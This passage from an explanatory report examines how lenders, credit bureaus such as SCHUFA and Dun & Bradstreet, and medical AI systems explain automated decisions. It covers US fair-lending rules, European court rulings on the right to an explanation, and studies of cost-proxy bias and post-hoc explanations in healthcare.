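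Simple models can have the same problem. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) tested several models on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. An interpretable logistic regression that used no sensitive traits gave favourable decisions to a disadvantaged ethnic and economic group at only 67 per cent of the rate for others. For a neural network that predicted defaults more accurately, the figure was 58 per cent.

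Training a model to reduce the disparity raised the figure to 84 per cent. The corrected model still ranked borrowers by risk better than the regression did, scoring 0.765 against 0.734 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Much of the disparity at this lender was therefore avoidable, but data from one lender cannot show whether this is true elsewhere.

In a speech on 16 November 2026, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr called for reducing the risk that AI reinforces biases in consumer lending, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). Rent and employment records sound relevant to a loan, and often are, but the Federal Reserve has warned that they can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

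An applicant's options after a refusal for a reason such as "rental history" depend partly on where the lender got the record. If it came from a consumer report, the lender has to name the company that supplied the report, and the applicant can get a free copy of her file from that company by asking within 60 days. She can then check it for mistakes, but it contains nothing about how rental histories affect other groups of applicants.

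### The law since 2022

In May 2022 the CFPB issued a circular, a statement of how it interprets the law, on lenders' use of complex algorithms. It warned that lenders could not excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by arguing that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the sample letters, which contain a checklist of common reasons. CFPB (2023) announced that lenders could not simply use the checklist if it did not reflect the actual reason for the refusal.

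This was aimed at the pseudo-explanations produced when a clerk or a program picks the nearest item from a list. Compliance Chief 360's *CFPB Warns Lenders on Use of AI to Deny Credit* gives the example of a lender that lowers someone's credit limit because of how they spend money. Citing "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to describe the spending that led to the cut. The second circular also addressed data that people would not expect a lender to use. The CFPB reasoned that applicants need more detail in such cases because they can't guess that the data counted against them.

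The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025 as part of a withdrawal of 67 guidance documents, which left lenders without an official statement of how the rules apply to AI. The National Consumer Law Center stresses that the agency did not reject the circulars' reasoning. The center is an advocacy group with an interest in that reading, but the text of the regulation supports it on the main point. ECOA and Regulation B still require specific reasons that accurately describe what the lender considered, and neither contains an exception for complicated models.

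The rules on unequal outcomes have changed much more. For decades, Regulation B included an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate. The test covered disparate impact, which occurs when a policy looks neutral but disproportionately harms one group and the lender can't justify it. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that removed the test and added a sentence stating that ECOA does not provide for it. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, as Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports.

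ECOA still prohibits intentional discrimination, so a lender that chose an input to keep out immigrants would break the law. But the applicants born abroad in the example could no longer rely on the effects test in Regulation B, even if another model predicted repayment just as well with a much smaller gap. Federal rules still entitle each of them to a true reason for the refusal, but give lenders less cause to look for disparities that the reasons don't reveal.

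The change may not last. In May 2026, two fair-lending groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, sued along with companies that work on detecting bias in credit models. They argue that ECOA itself allows claims of disparate impact and that the CFPB had no power to remove them. In November 2026, the CFPB asked the court to dismiss the case, according to ABA Banking Journal. Written arguments continue until 12 January 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal. It also says the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB, because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports such claims.

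State law can still be stricter. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that have kept strong rules against discrimination. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI in important decisions, including lending, that called for the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. Lawmakers then delayed it, and the state's rules on automated decisions are now due to take effect in January 2027.

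Bank examiners could look for disparities without waiting for a lawsuit. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The advocacy group Better Markets objects that the framework ignores the fair-lending risks that arise when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). If Better Markets is right, scrutiny could be weak even if lenders' letters convince no examiner. The American case therefore gives only limited support to the idea that unfair decisions go unchallenged because people feel they understand them, since the limits of the law may be much of the reason.

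### The case for short reasons

Lenders have good arguments for keeping the letters short. Few people would read a list of fifty factors, and longer explanations aren't necessarily safer. When Correll and colleagues added charts and profiles to a discriminatory model's predictions, people followed the predictions more. A short reason can also reveal a mistake quickly. Under the commentary, a lender that refuses someone over unpaid debts must give that as the reason, not merely say that it used a credit report. An applicant who has always paid on time then knows what to check.

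Lenders also worry that applicants who learn the exact weights will manipulate their scores. If opening a second bank account added ten points, people would open accounts without becoming more likely to repay, and the score would predict repayment less accurately. Competitors could also copy a model that was expensive to build. These concerns are reasonable, but they are stronger arguments against publishing the whole model than against adding a sentence to a refusal letter.

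A broader argument is that strict explanation requirements could discourage lenders from using models that help people get credit. *Fed's Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, has argued that AI can expand access to credit and that banks should decide for themselves how best to use it. A model that uses rent records, for example, could help someone who has paid her rent on time for years and never had a loan, but the records could also serve as a proxy for a protected trait. Only the model's results can show which effect is larger.

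None of this justifies giving applicants misleading reasons when a lender could easily avoid it. Before sending the letter, the lender can change each listed factor in the applicant's file, alone and together with the others, and run the model again. For the applicant who scored 40, it could then write: "Your income is low and your credit history is short. Improving only one of these would not have been enough." Those two sentences reveal almost nothing about the weights, and they would stop her from spending years on her credit history thinking it was all she needed. They describe only the model used for this decision, so the lender would not be promising to approve her later.

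## European credit scores: the Dun and Bradstreet ruling and SCHUFA's points system

American lenders have to name the factors behind a refusal but don't have to explain how those factors affected the decision. European law goes further by giving people who face certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The phrase doesn't specify how much a company must reveal, and two credit bureaus have spent years in court over it. Credit bureaus collect people's payment records and sell scores based on them to banks, shops and phone companies.

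### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the judges call CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK objected because her score was good. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) quotes the bureau's explanation that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

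Saying that the data were weighted equally explains very little. Suppose a bureau rates people's age, address and sex from 0 to 100 and averages the three ratings. Someone rated 90 on all three gets a score of 90, and someone rated 90, 90 and 0 gets 60. The bureau has weighted the data equally in both cases, but the second person can't tell that a single rating lowered her score by 30 points, or which one it was. The statement also can't explain why a business would turn away a customer with a good score, so even if it was true, it was a pseudo-explanation of the refusal.

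Austria's data protection authority ordered the bureau to give CK meaningful information. The bureau went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her, and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the City Council of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The council refused because it thought the bureau had met its obligation, although the bureau had told her nothing more since the judgment. The council had the power to act but accepted a simple account of the score without looking further. It may just have read the law differently, rather than felt that it understood the score.

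CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna asked an expert what the bureau would have to disclose. The expert's list had four items:

- the data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band.

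CK could use these to recalculate her score. The expert also wanted the bureau to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the information was accurate. The Viennese court thought no one could verify the bureau's account without all of this, and it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the GDPR requires.

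### Why a formula is not enough

The CJEU ruled in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The court suggested a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not concise and intelligible. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that a detailed description of every step in the decision is not enough either.

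A company therefore can't comply with the ruling by giving a readable explanation that misdescribes the model, since the explanation has to cover what the company actually did. It also can't just publish the whole model and leave the customer to work it out.

A counterfactual could satisfy both demands. For instance, the bureau might have told CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address two years longer. But the bureau would still choose which true statement to send, and CK could not test it, which is what worried the Viennese court. The expert's list is harder to read but much easier to check. A company could provide both the list and a counterfactual, because the court objected only to an algorithm without an explanation.

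The ruling also requires a company that claims the information is a trade secret to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU found that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

The Wisconsin judges who upheld Eric Loomis's sentence never saw the weights in COMPAS, but a European judge could now demand the weights in a similar system. This helps CK only if the judge or official can understand what the company hands over. According to Mondaq, the procedure is likely to add to the authorities' workload and raise questions about when and how companies should use it.

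### Other European rights to an explanation

The GDPR right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Credit bureaus used to be able to claim that the bank had made the decision, while the bank could refer the customer back to the bureau. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) compares this to ping-pong. The CJEU ended this practice in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. If a business relies heavily on a score when deciding about a contract, producing the score counts as an automated decision, and the bureau has to explain it.

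Two newer laws contain similar rights:

| Law | Who has to explain | When | What the explanation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Whoever makes the automated decision, including a bureau | The decision significantly affects the person | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using a high-risk AI system | The person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
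| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender | The credit check involves automated processing of personal data | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |

The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. The date matters little for loans, because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that the directive therefore takes precedence in credit scoring. (Górski would also require lenders to justify their decisions, not just explain them technically.)

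The directive's rules have applied since 20 November 2026, so their effects are not yet clear. Section 37a, a new provision on scoring in Germany's data protection act, took effect the same day. Its draft banned the use of address data without exception, which the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) opposed.

### The letters that SCHUFA sent in 2023

SCHUFA is a private company with data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population of Germany. Its scores help decide who gets a loan, a phone contract or a flat. Until 2026, it calculated them from about 250 pieces of information, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. It had separate scores for banks, savings banks, cooperative banks, telecommunications, retail and mail order, so one person could have six different scores at the same time.

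In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated the formula and its weights as trade secrets, as Blasek (2025) notes. A person who asked about her scores got a letter with a table of those that SCHUFA had sent to businesses in the past twelve months. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, describes four such letters from 2023. For each score they gave the date, the value, a rating level, the estimated probability that the person would pay, and a risk rating for each type of data. The types were:

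- general data, such as date of birth, sex and number of addresses;
- past payment defaults;
- credit activity in the previous year;
- the use of credit, such as the amount borrowed;
- the length of the credit history;
- in some cases, address data.

The ratings related to scores that businesses had actually received, but they did not show how much each type of data counted. Suppose SCHUFA rates a man's payment record at 95 out of 100 and his recent credit activity at 60. If the record makes up 80 per cent of the score and the activity 20 per cent, he gets 88. With the weights reversed, he gets 67. His letter could show the same risk ratings in both cases, so he could not tell from it whether applying for fewer credit cards would raise his score much.

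In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth, Bavaria, ordered SCHUFA to state what the credit score would have been without each item of data. This is more useful than a risk rating because it shows how much each item changed the score. It can still mislead when the effect of one item depends on another, as it did for the American loan applicant who needed both a higher income and a longer credit history.

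### A score that businesses did not see

The letters also contained a "base score", which SCHUFA gave as a percentage of a theoretical maximum of 100. SCHUFA had given consumers this score since 2008 as general guidance across industries, but Huertas points out that it did not match the industry scores businesses used.

For example, a woman with a base score of 96 per cent might try to buy a sofa on credit from an online shop. The shop receives a mail-order score of 85 per cent and refuses. If she looks up only her base score, she may conclude that SCHUFA had nothing to do with the refusal. She could also spend months trying to raise her base score, which the shop does not receive.

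The base score was reasonable as a rough guide to someone's credit record, but it was a pseudo-explanation when people used it to understand why a shop had refused them, because the number had played no part in the refusal. SCHUFA did not hide this completely, since the same letters listed the scores that businesses had received. The base score was therefore most misleading for people who never saw the full table. Four people who had received the letters still went to court for more information.

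### The judgments of October 2026

In October 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ruled for the four claimants and ordered SCHUFA to give them further information. SCHUFA appealed. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set the Dresden rulings aside and sent the cases back, but its reasoning partly favoured each side.

SCHUFA won on the question of when the right to an explanation arises. The court held that SCHUFA has to explain a score only if it was decisive for something with serious consequences, such as a refused contract. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, had reached a similar result in June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score, and a lower court thought it sufficient that the score could have affected him. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had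 made a concrete decision about him.

The Federal Court of Justice has made it easier for consumers to prove that a score led to a refusal. A refused customer can rarely show this because she can't see how the bank made its decision. In OLG Nürnberg (2025), an appeal court had nevertheless left the whole burden of proof on the consumer, reasoning that SCHUFA can't see how the bank decided either. Under the Federal Court's ruling, as Nicolas (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, courts start by presuming that the score was decisive if SCHUFA sent one to the business and the business made an unfavourable decision soon afterwards. Rijo reports that the Federal Court's judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much of consumers.

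The old letters help here because they list the date of each score SCHUFA sent. A woman who can show that a bank received her score on 3 May and turned her down on 5 May has the evidence she needs to raise the presumption.

If the right applies, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It can't refuse merely by calling the method a trade secret, and the letters from 2023 were not enough. The man with ratings of 95 and 60 would learn which counted for more. The court did not decide how precise the explanation has to be.

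The Dresden court must decide that and check whether each score was decisive. The claimants have to rewrite two parts of their requests that the judges found too vague, and the courts still have to settle who pays the claimants' lawyers. The judges also doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the base score. This is logical, because a score that no business uses can't be decisive, but it means SCHUFA may never have to explain the one score it made specially for consumers.

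Hubrig welcomes the rule on proof but objects that people can find out how SCHUFA weighs their data only after it has harmed them. The wording of the GDPR gives this objection some support, since it grants the right "at least" in cases of automated decisions, which may leave room for other cases. But explaining every score in detail would be a heavy burden when many scores affect nobody. Limiting explanations to people who have been harmed also makes unfair treatment between groups harder to find, because a consumer organization could collect explanations from people businesses had refused but not from similar people they had accepted.

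It is also uncertain how readily the lower courts will follow the judgments. A few weeks before they were issued, Janal (2026) argued in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that most German civil courts had kept their old positions after the European rulings and found new arguments for them.

### Twelve criteria and a sum

By then SCHUFA had changed its model. On 17 March 2026 it introduced a single score, from 100 to 999 points, to replace the base score and all six industry scores. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score. The new model is interpretable because the 250 pieces of information have become twelve criteria, each worth a certain number of points, and consumers can add up the points themselves. They can see their data and score for free in an online account.

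SCHUFA presents the change as voluntary. Huertas notes that other commentators consider it effectively unavoidable after the European rulings.

A record of payment problems, such as a default or an insolvency, lowers a person's score more than any other criterion. Someone with no such record gets 264 points. Someone who has resolved a problem gets 100 points at first, 135 after one year and 152 after two. If a problem is unresolved, SCHUFA does not calculate a score.

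One man complained to a consumer advice centre that the new system gave him 695 points, although he had more than €300,000 in ready money and no debts. Assuming that he also had no payment problems on record, 264 of his points came from that criterion and the other 431 from the remaining eleven. If SCHUFA had recorded a problem that he had just resolved, and nothing else had changed, his score would have developed like this:

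| | Payment record | Other eleven criteria | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment problems | 264 | 431 | 695 |
| Problem just resolved | 100 | 431 | 531 |
| One year later | 135 | 431 | 566 |
| Two years later | 152 | 431 | 583 |
| Problem unresolved | – | – | None |

He can work this out because the score is just the sum of the points. This gives him a faithful counterfactual that he can check without SCHUFA's help, which CK never got. A forgotten bill that he has since paid would still lower his score by 112 points two years later.

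The sum also helps to answer his complaint. If 264 is the most anyone can get for the payment record, the other eleven criteria are worth up to 735 points, and he lost 304 of them. None of the criteria measures how much money a person has, so he can now see that SCHUFA did not overlook his savings by mistake, though he may well think they should count.

It is less clear what all twelve criteria are. Besides payment problems, Huertas lists:

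- the number of credit accounts and the age of the oldest;
- the number of credit cards and the age of the oldest;
- the numbers of current accounts, telecommunications contracts and mail-order accounts;
- the number of credit enquiries and the date of the latest;
- the age of the SCHUFA record and the age of the consumer.

Huertas's list doesn't mention addresses. But people have complained that moving house lowered their scores, and one man had trouble getting SCHUFA to correct the age of his address, so the list is probably wrong on at least this point. Banks that copy such a summary into their letters could give customers a false account of even a transparent model.

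### Accuracy and the change of class

The new score uses about a twentieth as many inputs as the old one, so it may predict less well. SCHUFA says the new score is still highly accurate and that tests by its business customers confirmed this, but Huertas reports the claim without figures. The claim is plausible because simple rules applied to criminal records have done about as well as complex models. The best evidence would be the share of people in each score class who later failed to pay, under both the old system and the new.

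In a different set of figures, SCHUFA reports that 83 per cent of consumers stayed in the same score class, 9 per cent moved to a better one and 8 per cent moved to a worse one. Most of those who dropped went from "excellent" to "good". These figures measure how closely the two systems agree, much as fidelity does for a surrogate model. They would look the same if both systems were equally inaccurate.

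If the percentages hold for all 68 million people on file, about 5.4 million moved to a worse class under the new score and 6.1 million to a better one. If SCHUFA is right that the new score is as good as the old, this is a large real example of predictive multiplicity, because roughly one person in six changed class although nothing in their lives had changed.

Huertas suggests that, with fewer inputs in the SCHUFA score, banks may also need additional data or their own scoring models to tell borrowers apart as finely as before. A customer could then check every point of her SCHUFA score and still not know why the bank refused her, because the score would be only one input to the bank's opaque model.

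### How many businesses use the new score

Many businesses do not yet use the new score. SCHUFA reports that about 25 per cent of the companies that bought its industry scores have switched, including eight of its 100 largest customers. It expected about 50 per cent to have switched by the end of 2026, including 25 of the 100 largest. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval before switching, so SCHUFA will keep the old scores available until the end of 2028.

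SCHUFA's advertised claim that people and companies see the same score for the first time is true only for companies that have switched to the new score. A customer of any other company can look up her 820 points and recalculate them, but the company bases its decision on one of the old industry scores, so she is in much the same position as the woman with the base score. The new score is a better guide than the base score was, because she can see how it works and more companies will come to use it, but if the company refuses her, the new score explains the refusal no better.

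The October judgments therefore still matter, even though they concern letters about the old system. Until 2029, some businesses will keep refusing people because of old scores, and those people will need the right to an explanation. Businesses could reduce the confusion by stating in each refusal which score they used.

### What people complained about

The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, analysed complaints about the new score that consumer advice centres collected between March and May 2026. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) details individual cases that advisers found especially striking, so it can't show how common the problems are. vzbv also campaigns for consumers, but the cases do show what people object to when they can see the criteria.

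Many of them saw their scores fall when the system changed. One person complained that the old system had raised his score and the new one had sharply lowered it a day later. Others asked why their scores had dropped from "excellent" to "acceptable". When they contacted SCHUFA, some got only a general description of the method, and one man got no reply. Another was told only that his score was correct and that SCHUFA could not change it.

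This is surprising for a score that anyone is supposed to be able to add up. Part of the explanation may be that some people wanted to know why they had done better under the old system. The points show how a new score of 695 comes about, but nobody can explain the change without the old formula, which remains secret.

Other complaints were about the rules themselves. People lost points for moving house, switching to a cheaper bank account or not having had a credit card for long enough. One person asked why someone who had lived on credit for longer should get a better score. A 22-year-old objected that SCHUFA was treating the normal circumstances of his age as risks. Credit enquiries by companies can also lower a score, even if the customer pays every bill. SCHUFA now counts all enquiries within 28 days as one, so comparing several offers lowers the score less.

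These objections are much more precise than the letters of 2023 allowed. A person told then that her "length of credit history" was risky had little specific to dispute, whereas critics of the new score can ask SCHUFA to defend its rule about the oldest credit card. Transparency seems to have encouraged scrutiny here rather than complacency. But the complaints come only from people unhappy enough to seek advice, and many others may have looked at their points, felt that they understood them and not questioned them.

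Knowing the rules also changes what people do. Some people told the advice centres that they felt forced to choose contracts with their score in mind. SCHUFA wanted people to be able to influence their scores. Paying bills on time is a good way to do so, but keeping an expensive credit card for fifteen years to protect its points benefits only the bank that issued it.

### Testing whether the points are fair

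The published points show that a short credit history lowers the scores of young people and recent immigrants, but not whether people in these groups with short histories are more likely to miss payments. In Germany, as in the United States, a short history can be a proxy for a recent immigrant's birthplace.

SCHUFA could test this by comparing people with the same score. Suppose 10,000 people under 25 and 10,000 people over 50 score between 600 and 650. If 400 in each group later fail to pay, a score in this range indicates the same risk for both. If 400 of the older people but only 200 of the younger people fail to pay, the table makes the younger group look twice as risky as it is, and its members deserve more points. Anyone who knows the rules can describe this test, but only SCHUFA and its customers have the payment records to run it.

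Even with a good result, young people, including many who would have paid, could still fall below a bank's cut-off much more often than older people. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed over COMPAS because of the same conflict between two definitions of fairness, which no points table can resolve. SCHUFA names fairness as one of the four principles behind the new score and expects the score to help younger people, because it rises faster when they pay reliably. In a parliamentary question published by the Bundestag (2026), politicians from the left-wing party Die Linke argued that the new model leaves the structural problems unsolved. Figures on repayment by age and by length of residence in Germany would help show who is right.

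A consumer has no right to SCHUFA's scores and payment records by age group, because the GDPR entitles her only to information about herself. Article 58 lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their tasks. An authority that considered unequal treatment part of its job could therefore ask SCHUFA for these figures and compare them without relying on either the old letters or the new points.

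## Medical AI: whether an approximate explanation is better than none

SCHUFA could turn its credit score into a sum of points because credit records consist of facts that people can read, such as the age of a credit card. A chest X-ray is stored as a grid of pixel values, and a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. The most accurate systems for reading these images are usually deep neural networks, and nobody can trace how they get from the pixels to a diagnosis. A simpler system might miss more tumours, so the case for opaque models is stronger here than in credit or criminal justice. A hospital that wants to use an opaque model can provide an approximate explanation of its output or no explanation.

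Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, describe a mathematical argument that interpretability can cost accuracy. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the models a hospital could use, $\mathcal{I}$ the ones that people can follow, and $L(f)$ the error rate of model $f$. Since $\mathcal{I}$ is a part of $\mathcal{F}$,

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}L(f)\;\le\;\min_{f\in\mathcal{I}}L(f)$$

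The best interpretable model can therefore never outperform the best model overall. But the two can perform equally well, as Rudin argues they often do, and developers may not find the best model of either kind. They have to measure any loss from using an interpretable model on each task.

### Reasons found after the fact

Babic and Cohen want institutions to make this choice openly. They think methods such as LIME and SHAP let an institution pretend that it doesn't have to choose, and they compare these methods to a judge's clerk. In their example, a judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. This prisoner had not, so the clerk gives that as the reason. The pattern is real, but the clerk doesn't know whether the judge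 cared about diplomas, and the prisoner may spend a year earning one for nothing.

The comparison fits a surrogate trained on past decisions better than it fits LIME, because LIME runs altered files through the model, while the clerk can't ask the judge what she would have decided if the prisoner had had a diploma.

Babic and Cohen's longer example is an imaginary law school that admits students on their college grades and an entrance test. They made up data for 150 students and fitted two models. A weighted sum of grades and test score, which separates admission from rejection with a straight line, misclassified nine students, while a small neural network, which separates them with a curve, misclassified six. Suppose the school uses the network but explains it with a straight line that fits the curve well around a test score of 165. An applicant with a score of 175 would conclude from the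 line that she needs a grade average of about 3.0, when she actually needs 3.4.

LIME would reduce this error by fitting a new line near each applicant. Babic and Cohen object that applicants would then get different and sometimes contradictory rules, and that this shows the explanations are insincere. This objection is weaker, because a curve's slope varies, so two different lines can each describe it correctly near a different applicant. The school would mislead people if it presented one of the lines as its admissions rule, but it could avoid that by telling each applicant the range over which her line is accurate.

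They think developers should start with an interpretable model and use an opaque one only if there is evidence that it suits the task better, but they don't want the law to require interpretable models everywhere. For some decisions, they would give up a good deal of accuracy for interpretability. For example, a patient who is denied an organ transplant should be able to find out whether the system used her age, income or marital status. This trade-off makes sense for transplants, because patients compete for organs and people disagree about which factors should count. It is less persuasive for reading a scan, where the patient and the hospital both want the right answer.

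### Proven reliability instead of reasons

The philosopher Alex John London called a blanket preference for simpler medical models a "lethal prejudice", because less accurate systems put patients at risk. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) disagree with London in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, but they mention a study that suggests many patients share his priorities. In that study, members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

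Durán and Jongsma developed this view into a theory called computational reliabilism in 2021. They argue that a doctor may rely on an opaque system if a reliable process produces its results. Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that by "reliable" they mean more than a high test score. Developers must have built and maintained the system by sound methods, and its output must be a reliable guide to the decision at hand. A program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this standard however well it did on its test data, because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality.

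Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of opaque AI may apply a double standard. Doctors are opaque too, since people often misjudge their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. Patients may not notice this, because people overestimate how well they understand a radiologist's reasoning. If a hospital trusts a radiologist because of her record, it seems inconsistent to demand more of software with a better record.

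Babic and Cohen reply that society excuses judges from reporting the real reasons for their decisions because judges often can't know them, but the designer of an algorithm can choose a model whose reasons anyone can read. This is a good answer only when an interpretable model performs about as well as an opaque one. A fault in a widely sold system can also harm patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, while a radiologist's blind spot harms only her own patients. That is a strong reason to test the system's results more thoroughly than a doctor's, but it doesn't follow that anyone has to explain them.

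### Right about costs and wrong about need

The comparison with aspirin holds only if the tests measure what matters. Trials of a painkiller measure pain, but tests of a medical algorithm often measure how well it predicts a proxy for health. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes one such case.

The algorithm helped American health systems choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically. The hospital referred others in the top 45 per cent to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

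The algorithm used insurance data such as age, sex, diagnoses, medications and earlier costs, but not race. From these it predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. The researchers compared 6,079 black patients with 43,539 white patients:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average number of chronic illnesses at the cut-off for automatic entry | 4.8 | 3.8 |

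Black and white patients with the same score had almost equal costs, but at the cut-off the black patients were considerably sicker. This was because less money was spent on their care. They cost about $1,800 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to treatment.

If two patients are equally ill but one receives $10,000 of care a year and the other $8,200, an algorithm that ranks patients by predicted cost will place the second lower, even if its predictions are perfect. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until both groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

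The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with diagnoses and test results, such as blood pressure and blood sugar, separately for each race. An explanation of the model would probably not have revealed it. A faithful SHAP list might have named earlier costs, diagnoses and medications, all of which sound like sensible grounds for offering extra care. A points table trained to predict costs could have been just as unfair.

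Telling doctors prominently that the score predicted spending would have been more useful, because they could then have asked whether spending was a good measure of need. This describes the model's purpose, so nobody has to examine its inner workings to provide it. But doctors would still have needed the comparison by race to learn which patients the score disadvantaged.

Durán and Jongsma could fairly reply that the algorithm fails their standard, since cost is a poor guide to need. But cost looked like a reasonable guide until somebody checked. The remedy also fits their view, because it changed what the model predicted and left it as opaque as before. The researchers trained their own models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic illnesses. The researchers then worked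 with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and the new version reduced that gap by 84 per cent.

### What doctors do with the answer

Even a system that predicts the right thing helps patients only if doctors use it well. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that a less accurate system may therefore be better for patients if doctors can understand it. Let $a$ be the share of cases that the system gets right, $r$ the share of its correct answers that doctors follow, and $c$ the share of its mistakes that they correct. The share of patients who end up with the right decision is

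$$q=a\,r+(1-a)\,c$$

Here is how a weaker system could come out ahead, using invented figures:

| | System is right | Doctors follow right answers | Doctors correct mistakes | Right decisions per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque system | 95% | 90% | 20% | 865 |
| Interpretable system | 92% | 95% | 50% | 914 |

If doctors treated both systems alike, the more accurate, opaque one would lead to more correct decisions, provided doctors were more likely to follow a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. The argument for the interpretable system therefore depends on whether being able to read a model changes what doctors do. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to reject algorithms that seemed opaque to them, but they cite no trial in which patients did better with a less accurate, interpretable system.

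There is better evidence that people can fail to benefit from an accurate system. Buijsman describes an experiment in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 86 per cent of the time, but people were right 53.9 per cent of the time with its help and 55.5 per cent without it. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of cases. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications. Those whose AI was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

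These results are a problem for anyone who judges a system by accuracy alone, though neither experiment involved doctors or tested an interpretable alternative. Buijsman accepts that people who care only about outcomes have no reason to reject an opaque system if it still produces better results in practice.

Post-hoc explanations might improve how doctors use an opaque system. Buijsman's review finds that the usual kinds have made little or no difference to people's decisions, although explanations designed to make an answer easier to check have sometimes helped. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) gives a more encouraging example. Radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI highlighted the parts of the image that most influenced it than when it gave only its answer.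 They followed the AI more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong, so both $r$ and $c$ went up.

The highlighting can help a radiologist even if it reveals little about how the network reached its result, because it shows her where to look and she can judge for herself whether the spot is a lesion. Her patient can see the same spot but may not be able to tell whether the AI is right.

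Explanations of this kind can also give false comfort. The 2025 defence cites a study in which such methods produced reassuring pictures even for untrained networks. It recommends safeguards, such as making doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's, or showing them several explanations. It also questions holding AI explanations to a higher standard than human ones, which are often biased and make people overconfident too. Those flaws are a reason to check doctors' explanations more carefully, but they don't justify a hospital presenting a false account of its model as true.

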